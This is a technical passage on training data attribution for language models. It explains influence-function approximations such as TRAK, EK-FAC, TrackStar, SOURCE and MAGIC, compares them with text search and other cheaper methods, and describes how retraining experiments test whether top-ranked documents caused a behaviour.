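A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every document is impractical. Random projection shortens each gradient to $k$ numbers by multiplying it by a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows of random numbers. Each of the $k$ numbers is a weighted sum of all the original entries, and dot products between the shortened gradients stay close to those between the full gradients.

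With Gaussian random numbers, projection typically shifts the cosine similarity of two perpendicular gradients away from zero by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.004 for $k = 65{,}536$. This error is negligible for one pair of documents, but among hundreds of millions of unrelated documents, some would score above 0.02 by chance. That could matter if the relevant documents score only slightly higher.

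*TRAK* (2023) uses the shortened gradients to approximate the curvature too. If $\Phi$ is a table with one shortened gradient per row, the score is

$$I(z) = (P\nabla f)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}(P\nabla L(z))$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is only $k \times k$, so inverting it is feasible. It stands in for the curvature because the loss curves strongly in directions where many documents have large gradients. Unlike this version, the original method differentiates a margin between the right answer and the alternatives instead of the loss, and it combines scores from several models. Combining models is rarely possible in pretraining, where training even one is expensive.

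In the *TRAK* experiments, accuracy rose with the number of projected dimensions, $k$, peaked and then fell, which the paper tentatively attributes to stronger compression having a stabilising effect. Too few dimensions can ruin the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses a simplified statistical model in which projection shrinks a training example's influence on itself in proportion to $k/d$, where $d$ is the original number of dimensions. The paper's bound on the influence of an unrelated example shrinks only with the square root of $k/d$. Keeping one dimension in a hundred could therefore reduce the real signal a hundredfold and the noise only tenfold.

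### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

Grosse and colleagues kept the full gradients and approximated the curvature instead. Earlier work computed $H^{-1}\nabla f$ with an iterative algorithm that often needs thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Their method, EK-FAC, builds an approximate curvature matrix that is easy to invert and reuses it for every query. In their tests, it was about as accurate as the iterative algorithm and orders of magnitude faster.

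It starts from a simpler approximation, K-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. Consider a layer that turns $M$ inputs into $P$ outputs through a table of $M \times P$ weights. For a single token, the gradient of these weights is the layer's input vector $a$ combined with the gradient at its output, $s$, every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. If $a$ and $s$ vary independently, the layer's curvature splits into two much smaller matrices:

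$$G_\ell \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[ss^\top] = A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying a copy of $S$ by each entry of $A$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would have $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 285 million.

The assumption of independence is only roughly true, so EK-FAC corrects part of the error. It keeps the directions (eigenvectors) that $A \otimes S$ picks out but measures afresh how large the gradients are along each one. In these directions the score is a simple sum:

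$$I(z) = \sum_i \frac{q_i\, d_i}{\Lambda_i + \lambda}$$

Here $q_i$ and $d_i$ are the query's and the document's gradients along direction $i$, and $\Lambda_i$ is the measured curvature. This is the two-parameter calculation extended to millions of directions. For the layer above, EK-FAC has to store 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights, so Grosse and colleagues added a further approximation within each layer for their largest models.

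EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also scored only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process each token separately, and held the attention parameters fixed. They acknowledge that this probably misses some influence. This is a particular problem for studying in-context learning, because induction heads are attention components. Leaving out attention was a choice in their implementation, and other methods include it.

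Separating the layers lets a document's score split exactly into contributions from each layer. The score also splits by token, but the token contributions are harder to interpret. If a page contains "President George Washington" and the model benefits from learning to predict "George", the contribution appears at "President", where the model makes the prediction.

Sindlinger and colleagues combined the two kinds of approximation by fitting K-FAC to compressed gradients. They left out the eigenvalue correction because it did not clearly improve their results and required another pass over the data.

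### Combining the corrections

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus. It turns each text into a short vector and scores a document by the cosine between its vector and the query's:

$$u(z) = R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad I(z) = \frac{u(z)\cdot u(q)}{\|u(z)\|\,\|u(q)\|}$$

Here $q$ is the query, and $V$ holds the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the training algorithm had already estimated. Dividing by the square root of $V$ reduces the weight of parameters whose gradients are always large. $P$ then projects the gradient down to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ corrects for the remaining curvature. *TRAK* corrects only after projection has mixed the parameters together, so it can't adjust them individually.

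When Chang and colleagues traced factual prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", many of the top documents merely resembled the wording of the template. They therefore built the matrix $R$ mostly from the gradients of the queries, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99, and only slightly from those of the training documents. This suppresses what all the queries have in common, about 1,000 of the 65,536 components.

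The adjustment gives more specific results, but $R$ is no longer an estimate of the curvature of the training loss. Because of this and the normalisation, a TrackStar score can rank documents but does not predict how much the loss would change. The adjustment could also remove the signal in a study of in-context learning. If every query has the same format of repeated examples, the adjustment may suppress the documents from which the model learned to use that format.

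Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and its full corpus of 365 million documents (160 billion tokens), without first narrowing the corpus by sampling or text search. They used gradients for every parameter except the token embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers.

### Following the training path

All the methods so far except TracIn look at the model at one moment. Another family follows the effect of a document from the step at which the model read it to the end of training. If the model read $z$ at step $t^*$ and training ended at step $T$, the effect on the query's loss is approximately

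$$I(z) \approx \eta_{t^*}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(\mathbf{I} - \eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*})$$

TracIn lacks the product in the middle. Each later step multiplies the document's effect by $\mathbf{I} - \eta_t H_t$, which shrinks it fastest in directions of high curvature.

In the two-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves the effect along the first parameter, because $1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, but shrinks the effect along the second by only 5 per cent. If the model trains on A or B at the last step, A has five times the effect of B. If three more steps follow, B has the larger effect, and after twenty steps, A has almost none. When the model trains on a document at every step of a long run, adding up the effects gives multipliers of 1/10 and 1, which are the inverse curvatures. Influence functions are thus the special case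 in which training has run long enough for the order of the documents to stop mattering.

The exact calculation requires the curvature at every step. SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each. A direction with curvature $h$ then gets the following multiplier over a segment of $K$ steps:

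$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}$$

For high curvature, this multiplier is close to $1/h$. For very low curvature, it cannot exceed $\eta K$, the total distance training could have moved the parameters per unit of gradient. With 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, a curvature of 0.01 gives a multiplier of about 1, whereas $1/h$ would give 100. SOURCE therefore gets much of the effect of damping from the length of training, so the researcher does not have to pick a damping constant. It can also account for changes in the learning rate and for when a document appeared in training.

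MAGIC does without these approximations. It gives every document a weight $w_z$, treats the whole training run as one long calculation, and works backwards through it to find

$$I(z) = -\frac{\partial f(\theta_T(w))}{\partial w_z}$$

One backward pass of MAGIC gives the exact derivative for every document, but only for one query or one average of several queries. The researcher also has to train the model with software that can reproduce each step. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to avoid saving the model after all $n$ steps. The original method saves a number of states proportional to $\log n$ but repeats much of the training, while Bergson's saves about $\sqrt{n}$ states and repeats far less. For a run of Pythia's length, 143,000 steps, that is about 378 saved states. On a small fine-tuned model, MAGIC predicted the results of retraining far better than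 SOURCE, EK-FAC or TrackStar.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines where methods that follow the training path can go wrong. The biggest mismatch between the formulas and real training is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and uses them to scale each parameter's step. Removing a document therefore also changes those averages, which changes later steps.

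Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with training replays that left one example out of one step. For GPT-2, a small, older model, trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with the replays from 0.37 to 0.73.

The remaining error comes mostly from using the slope to approximate the true path. It grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the model trains on the document. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate Deng and colleagues tested to 0.28 at a rate twelve times as high. Pretraining lasts many thousands of steps at relatively high rates, so the approximation is likely to be worst for documents used early in training. Deng and colleagues did not test a full pretraining run or any model above about 1 billion parameters.

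### What a trace costs

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of computing gradients at 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 to run the model forwards and 4 to work backwards. The rest is arithmetic. Five million documents of 500 tokens each make 2.5 billion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that comes to

$$6 \times (7\times10^9) \times (2.5\times10^9) \approx 10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

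A single GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about three days to score 2.5 billion tokens. If the model trained on 2 trillion tokens, scoring all of them would take 800 times as long, or nearly seven years. This is about as much computation as pretraining, because each token needs the same forward and backward calculation. Grosse and colleagues make the same comparison and estimate the cost at millions of dollars for models of the time. Chang and colleagues trained their model on its corpus twice, so computing one gradient per document took about half as much computation as training.

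There are two ways to avoid repeating that computation for every query. One is to store the gradients. At 16 bits per number, a full gradient of the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so five million of them would fill 70 petabytes. Compressed to 65,536 numbers, each takes up 131 kilobytes and the whole set 655 gigabytes, which fits on one large disk. A new query then takes fewer than $10^{12}$ operations, compared with $10^{20}$ for recomputing the gradients. Compressed the same way, gradients for the 365 million documents in Chang and colleagues' corpus would take up about 48 terabytes.

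The other way is to collect all the queries first and compute each document's gradient only once, comparing it with every query before discarding it. This needs almost no disk space, and the documents' gradients can stay uncompressed. But the queries' gradients have to fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues approximated each layer of a query's gradient by a matrix of rank 32, which takes about 655,000 numbers to store for the layer of 67 million weights. They report negligible error and could hold hundreds of queries at once. Adding a query later means computing every document's gradient again.

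Storing compressed gradients works well for open-ended exploration, while a single pass with full gradients is better for a fixed set of queries. Methods that follow the training path take more compute. TracIn and SOURCE need gradients at several checkpoints, and MAGIC needs another backward pass through the whole training run for each query.

Researchers can now use Bergson, an open-source library by Quirke and colleagues, instead of writing this code themselves. It supports both ways of handling gradients, includes TrackStar, EK-FAC, SOURCE and MAGIC, and can record separate gradients for individual attention heads. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, it could handle models of up to 72 billion parameters for gradient similarity and 14 billion for EK-FAC. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. They ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model,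 but only for fine-tuning a small set of added parameters, rather than the full model, on 130 million tokens.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer library that speeds up the calculation, often by not writing out the gradient. A layer's inputs and output gradients at each token fully determine its gradient, so the library can compute exact dot products directly from them. For a text of 512 tokens and the layer of 67 million weights, they come to 10.5 million numbers. For long texts, writing out the gradient takes less computation, so the library estimates how much each method needs and uses the one that needs less. It can also collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to the training loop.

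Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 GPUs. Part of its advantage over Bergson in the curvature methods comes from compression, since Bergson used full-sized curvature matrices in the comparison. Each run scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. The benchmark shows that the calculation fits on a single machine, but searching billions of tokens with a 110-billion-parameter model would take far more computing time.

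## Finding documents by text search and other cheaper means

Gradients take a lot of compute, and several methods that need less also list training documents for a given output. Most of them compare texts without using the model, so they cannot show what the model learned from a document. They are still worth trying first because they work better than gradients for some questions.

### Searching by words

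BM25, the usual formula for text search, scores a document by the words it shares with the query. A shared word counts for more if few documents contain it. Each repetition of the word adds less than the one before, and a long document gets less credit for a word than a short one. For a query $q$ and a document $z$, a common version is

$$\text{BM25}(q,z) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{2.2\,c_w}{c_w + 1.2\,(0.25+0.75\,r_z)}$$

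Here $N$ is the number of documents, $n_w$ is how many of them contain the word $w$, $c_w$ is how often $w$ occurs in $z$, and $r_z$ is the length of $z$ divided by the average length.

Suppose the query is "Carleton country", and 4 of 1,000 documents contain "Carleton" while 200 contain "country". The logarithm is 5.40 for "Carleton" and 1.61 for "country". A document of average length that mentions "Carleton" once scores 5.40, and one that mentions "country" five times scores 2.85. If the Carleton document were twice as long, it would score 3.84. A page that refers to the college only as "the liberal arts school in Northfield, Minnesota" scores zero, because it shares no words with the query.

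Embedding search can find such pages. A separate model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the search returns the texts whose vectors are nearest to the query's. But neither embedding search nor BM25 uses the model under study. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that BM25 therefore cannot explain why a given model makes a particular claim.

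### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

Chang and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter model to measure how much text search and influence differ. They took 5,415 facts, such as that Carleton College is in the USA, and searched for each with BM25, TrackStar and an embedding model called Gecko. In one test they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with an average of 2.5 stating each fact. In the other they searched the model's full pretraining corpus. That corpus had no labels showing which documents state which fact, so a second language model judged this. A manual check found error rates of 11 to 13 per cent in its judgements.

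The researchers assessed each list in two ways. First, they checked whether it contained a document that states the fact. They report how often one appeared in the top ten, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives a list 1 point if the first such document is in first place, 1/2 if in second, and so on. Second, they trained the finished model for a single step on each of the top ten documents separately, and averaged the changes in the probability of the right answer.

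| Texts searched | Method | Stating document in top ten | MRR | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| | Gecko | 79.4% | 0.620 | +0.31% |
| | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| Full pretraining corpus | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| | Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. Training on the Wikipedia sentences already known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 per cent. The same pattern held on the Wikipedia sentences for two other wordings of the prompts.

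Many of TrackStar's top documents support the answer indirectly. The first result for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa) was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes on Ethiopia. The first result for the person Disneyland is named after was a page saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. The model may well base its answer on such associations when it has learned little about the person or place. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement returned for the city where Cadillac was founded.

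The single-step test somewhat favours gradient methods, because they estimate roughly what it measures, the effect of one small training step. Even so, a gradient method that did not normalise for length raised the probability by only 0.04 per cent on the full corpus, and it often retrieved long, irrelevant pages. A more serious limitation is that the test starts from the finished model, so it can miss pages from which the model learned the fact early in training.

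Text search is more accurate than influence scores for checking whether a corpus contains a fact or the answer to a test question. It also takes far fewer resources, since TrackStar's stored gradients for the full corpus took up 87 terabytes. Influence scores are better for finding text that will make an answer more likely. The gap between the two methods may narrow with better models, as TrackStar ranked documents that state a fact higher for larger models and after longer training.

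Text search is less useful for tracing abilities, because documents don't state them in words that a search could match. The text-search method BM25 is still a necessary baseline in controlled tests, because an influence ranking that does no better than BM25 is not worth the extra compute.

### Exact matches

A search can also look for whole phrases that a model has reproduced word for word, rather than for shared words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this across trillions of training tokens within seconds. The system uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the system can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 comparisons for a trillion tokens.

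According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), OLMoTrace splits the output into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the corpus. It adjusts the runs so that they don't break words and drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain the remaining runs.

OLMoTrace's matches for an answer about Celine Dion included "performing at a young age and gained" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The first could come from a biography of almost any singer. Deleting the page that OLMoTrace displays for it might not change the answer, because the model could have learned the phrase from many other pages. The second is more specific, but the model may have learned about the win from a page that worded it differently. A match proves that the text was in the corpus, which helps when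 checking whether a model copied something, but it does not show that the model would have answered differently without that page.

Failing to find a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The paper reports that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its MRR was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. Every new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many files share.

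### Counting words in the corpus

Researchers can also check whether a model does better on things that its corpus mentions more often, without singling out individual documents. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, and found that models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted pairs of related phrases, one from a task's input and one from its output. The counts tracked the models' probabilities more closely for factual questions than for translation and reasoning.

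These correlations are hard to interpret because common things differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Small numbers are common, but sums with small numbers are also easier. A famous person appears in many documents that mention a given fact about them and in many more that don't, and either kind might help the model answer. A model that always guesses "United States" will do well on facts with that answer, which also tend to have high counts. To limit this problem, Chang and colleagues allowed at most 25 facts with the same relation and answer in each frequency band.

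Counts can also be wrong. One fact in that dataset was about something called "City", so a search for its name also matched ordinary uses of the word.

Retraining can separate the effect of frequency from some of these confounds. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a model without the documents relevant to certain questions, its accuracy on those questions fell. Counting alone is useful for spotting that an ability depends on the corpus, but it requires knowing which words to count and doesn't identify the documents that mattered.

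### Nudging the model and watching the documents

Another method that takes little compute does use the model. It estimates how training on the output would change the model's loss on each document, rather than how training on each document would change the output. Ko and colleagues use the term "mirrored influence hypothesis" for the idea that the two directions agree. For influence functions, they agree exactly if the target measure $f$ is the loss on the output, because $H$ is symmetric and the score $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ therefore stays the same when the output and the document swap places.

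In practice, the researcher takes a few training steps that make the output less likely, then measures how much the loss on each document rises. After one small step of size $\alpha$, the rise is approximately

$$L(z,\theta+\alpha\nabla f) - L(z,\theta) \approx \alpha\,\nabla f^\top\nabla L(z)$$

This is the plain dot product from gradient similarity, so it has the same weakness of ignoring curvature. But the researcher only has to run the model forwards on each document, which by the rule of thumb above takes a third of the computation of a gradient. This advantage disappears with many separate queries, because each one needs its own altered model and another pass through the corpus, while researchers can reuse stored gradients.

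Ko and colleagues tested the hypothesis mainly on small image classifiers. For single images and a simple classifier, the correlation between the two directions was about 0.97 or higher. For a small neural network it was above 0.85, but to make the effects large enough to measure, they had to compare groups of images and mislabel many of them. They also traced facts in a fine-tuned language model, where the reversed method had an MRR of 0.21 among 15,000 candidates, compared with 0.17 for TracIn. Both methods had a time limit, so part of that advantage is speed.

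In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) alter two copies of the model, making a given output more likely in one and less likely in the other. They correct each step with a rough estimate of the curvature, then rank each document by the absolute difference between the two copies' losses on it. They used small GPT-2-style models trained on either 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts or 2 million tokens of literary texts.

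Berdoz and colleagues trained each model for one step on the documents that a method ranked highest, then measured the relative change in the output's probability. With the top ten Wikipedia texts, the probability changed by 78 per cent for their method, 57 per cent for BM25 and 9 per cent for TrackStar, which was no better than random texts. This seems to contradict the results of Chang and colleagues, but Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models, tested whole generated sentences, and used a version of TrackStar without the adjustment that suppresses what all the queries have in common.

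The measure is also different because it counts a fall in probability as well as a rise. The ranking uses absolute values, so a document that works against the output can rank as high as one that supports it. This makes the method unsuitable on its own for choosing text to strengthen an ability. Retraining provides some better evidence that the method finds documents that matter. When Berdoz and colleagues removed its top 20, 50 or 100 literary texts and retrained from scratch, the loss rose more than it did after removing the other methods' choices, but they did this for only four outputs.

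### Training a model to identify sources

A developer can build tracing into training. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset a tag and trains the model on every example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer, and the other adds a trigger token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. After training, adding the trigger to a prompt makes the model output a tag along with its answer.

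In tests with five datasets and two 8-billion-parameter models, the tag was right about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent or less for BM25. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at 98 to 99 per cent. Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect more than the style of the text, because they stayed accurate when the answers were single letters and the text-matching methods failed. However, the test questions were new to the models. A correct tag shows that a model can recognise which dataset a question belongs with, but not that its answer depended on that dataset.

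Adding the method to a finished model also requires further training. Mo and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come after pretraining, and leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained a separate network to match a model's answers with documents, without changing how the model itself was trained. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then continued training nine models on them. The corpus also contained paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. The matching network learned to score true sources above decoys and other wrong documents, and they tested it on articles held back from its training.

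For plain questions, the matcher put a correct source in the top ten 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for the best of eleven search methods on each model. The averages across five styles of question were 52.2 and 37.3 per cent. Both did poorly on indirect questions, at 17.7 and 12.0 per cent. The improvement varied by model. For the smallest, an ordinary embedding search did almost as well on plain questions, at 77.1 per cent compared with the matcher's 78.2.

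These scores don't show how often the matcher ranked a decoy above the true source, because a list counts as a success even when this happens. The eleven search methods included neither BM25 nor any influence method. Li and colleagues treat a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, and caution against reading it as proof that the document caused the answer.

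## Testing whether the top-ranked documents caused the behaviour

A high influence score makes a document only a candidate cause, because the score does not measure what would have happened without the document. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), a major lesson of recent work is that researchers should distinguish the quantity they want to know from the approximation they use to estimate it.

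A document can share several features with a query, and the score does not show which one mattered. A page of English–German word pairs might score well on translation prompts because it teaches German words, or only because it has the same layout of short, repeated lines. A researcher has to change the training data to tell these explanations apart.

### From reading to retraining

Reading the top documents takes little effort, catches obvious failures such as a list full of cookie notices, and suggests what the documents might have in common. But people see patterns easily, and Matlin and colleagues warn that a readable label is only a hypothesis, since a text's structure, source or vocabulary can each produce the same score. A fairer test is to mix the top documents with equal numbers of random documents and top BM25 matches, and hide from the reader which is which. If "step-by-step explanations"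 are just as common among the random documents, they are a general feature of the corpus and don't explain the ability.

Continued pretraining takes the least compute of the tests that change the model. The researcher briefly trains one copy of the model on the top documents and another on the same amount of random text. If the first copy improves more at the behaviour, the model in its present state can learn something about the behaviour from those documents. If it doesn't, the documents may still have contributed to the behaviour earlier in training.

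Starting from more than one checkpoint reduces that ambiguity. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses a trial of this kind to compare ways of selecting pretraining data. The model trains on 100,000 selected examples for only 200 steps, once from an early checkpoint and once from a later one.

Unlearning works in the opposite direction. The researcher trains the finished model to predict the documents worse, usually while trying to preserve its performance on other text, and checks whether the behaviour weakens. This takes less compute than retraining without the documents, but is a poor substitute for it. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressed behaviour came back after the model trained on independent facts. Those facts could not have taught the model the missing information, so it must still have been in the parameters. Unlearning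 can also damage related knowledge, which may be enough to weaken the behaviour. Matlin and colleagues would use unlearning only to screen candidates for a proper test.

Researchers can test whether the top-ranked documents caused an ability by retraining the model with those documents removed or repeated. If the ability weakens when they are removed, but not when random documents are, then the model depended on them in that training run. Removal can miss real causes because other documents may teach the same thing. Repeating the documents instead tests whether more of the same text would have helped. Chen and colleagues did both in their study of induction heads. Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model, so most use a small one.

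If a retraining test fails, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the scores may have picked out the wrong documents. Matlin and colleagues suggest checking the scores against retraining in a small model before giving up on the explanation. Whole documents may also be the wrong unit to test. In one attempt to reduce toxicity, deleting whole documents achieved little because only a few tokens in each were responsible.

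### What to compare with

Removing documents makes the corpus smaller and changes its mixture, so the comparison run should omit randomly chosen documents with the same total number of tokens. Ideally, these documents should be similar to the top-ranked ones. If the top-ranked documents are mostly long encyclopedia articles, the comparison run should omit other long encyclopedia articles. Otherwise the test may show only that encyclopedias are useful. A further run should omit the top BM25 matches, as a baseline.

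Training runs differ by chance even on identical data, so each version of the corpus needs several runs with different seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, including the initial parameters and the order of the documents.

The researcher should also test abilities that the documents are not supposed to affect. Suppose that removing the top documents lowers accuracy at labelling headlines by five points. If arithmetic and reading comprehension also fall by five points, the documents were probably just good training text in general. Matlin and colleagues want every change to the data tested on the target ability, neighbouring abilities, safety and general language modelling. They would reject a change that caused an unacceptable loss on any of these, even if it improved another.

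### The linear datamodeling score

The tests above concern one set of documents. To find out whether a scoring method is reliable in general, researchers compare its predictions with many retrainings. They draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, train a model on each, and measure the loss $f(\theta_{S_j})$ on the query. The method predicts that a subset with a higher total score will give a lower loss. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between prediction and result:

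$$\text{LDS} = \text{spearman}\Big(\big(-\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j} I(z)\big)_{j=1}^{M},\ \big(f(\theta_{S_j})\big)_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

A method that puts all the subsets in the right order scores 1, and one that orders them at random scores about 0.

Take a corpus of four documents with influence scores $a = 5$, $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $d = -2$. We train on five subsets of two documents each and get these invented losses:

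| Subset | Total score | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 8 | 1 | 2.10 | 2 |
| a, c | 6 | 2 | 2.04 | 1 |
| b, c | 4 | 3 | 2.20 | 4 |
| a, d | 3 | 4 | 2.16 | 3 |
| c, d | −1 | 5 | 2.31 | 5 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula gives

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0.8$$

The method did well, but it wrongly ranked the pair of documents a and b above the pair a and c. This could happen if a and b are glossaries with mostly the same words, since a model trained on one gains little from training on the other.

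Jiao and colleagues say the LDS requires hundreds of retrainings, and they consider it infeasible beyond smaller language models. It also doesn't test the effect of removing a whole type of document, which matters for tracing abilities. A random half of a large corpus still contains about half of the glossaries, quizzes and other types of document, so a method can have a good LDS and still be wrong about what would happen if all the glossaries were removed.

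### Taking a pattern out of the corpus

To test influence functions, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, removed every sentence they could find that had it, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the behaviour, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

Four of the properties were grammatical: reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), the word order of questions ("Which girls ran?"), "there" with quantifiers ("There are few cars" is correct, but "There are all cars" is not), and negative polarity items such as "anymore", which need a negative. The researchers used an automatic parser to find the relevant sentences. The other properties were individual facts that connect two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, they removed sentences containing both names, and also sentences containing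 just one of them if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For facts, the researchers added a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar, K-FAC and BM25, and ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right version than the wrong one. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that had the property. The grammar results below are for the largest model, and the fact accuracies include only facts with enough support in the corpus.

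| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Best precision of an influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | lower |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | lower |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about equal |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | lower |
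| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | lower |

Filtering lowered accuracy on three of the four grammar patterns to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, or below it. This is good evidence that the models had learned those patterns from the removed sentences. Accuracy on the fourth pattern, "there", stayed above that level. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences and that the pattern is easy enough to learn from what remained. With only 68 million tokens of training text, filtering lowered accuracy on "there" by 23.2 points.

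K-FAC had the highest precision on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar had the highest on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. In most combinations of property, method and model size, sentences with the property also had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus. For reflexives, they did not with gradient similarity or even with K-FAC.

BM25's perfect result on reflexives was relatively easy to achieve, because the subtraction leaves a search for a single word, such as "himself", and nearly any sentence with that word counts as a hit. Still, a researcher who wanted those sentences would have found them faster with a text search than with influence functions.

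Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten for grammar were more loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive but connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For negative polarity items, the list included sentences with a negative but no such item, or an item but no negative. About 30 per cent of the sentences with both used a different item from the query, such as "ever" where the query had "at all". The equivalent figure was 11.3 per cent for "there" and under 3 per cent for the other two patterns. This is some evidence that the model generalised from one polarity item to another, but there is very little that it generalised from one reflexive to another.

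For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten contained both names and 66 per cent contained only one. Others stated the same relation for a different answer, such as the capital of Germany when the query was about France, or used wording like "capital of" without either name. Precision counted all of these as misses because it required both names. This is harsh, because the filter had also removed many sentences with only one name, so some of the misses were among the sentences whose removal changed the model.

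The retraining did not test these looser matches, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences with the property rather than those with the highest scores. We know that reflexive sentences mattered for reflexives, but finding out whether sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" also mattered would require training another pair of models.

Few facts depended on the removed sentences. The filtered model lost 52 of the facts that the full model had learned from the openly licensed text, and 261 of those learned from Wikipedia. On the openly licensed text, the full model knew about 113 of the 601 facts that had enough support. The filtered model's accuracy was only 3.7 points lower, or about 22 facts, so it must also have gained about 30 facts that the full model didn't know.

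Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format, since a model trained without the sentences about Warsaw is less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. That may be right, but the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and each was trained only once, so some of the 52 losses and 30 gains could be due to chance.

### When chance is larger than the effect

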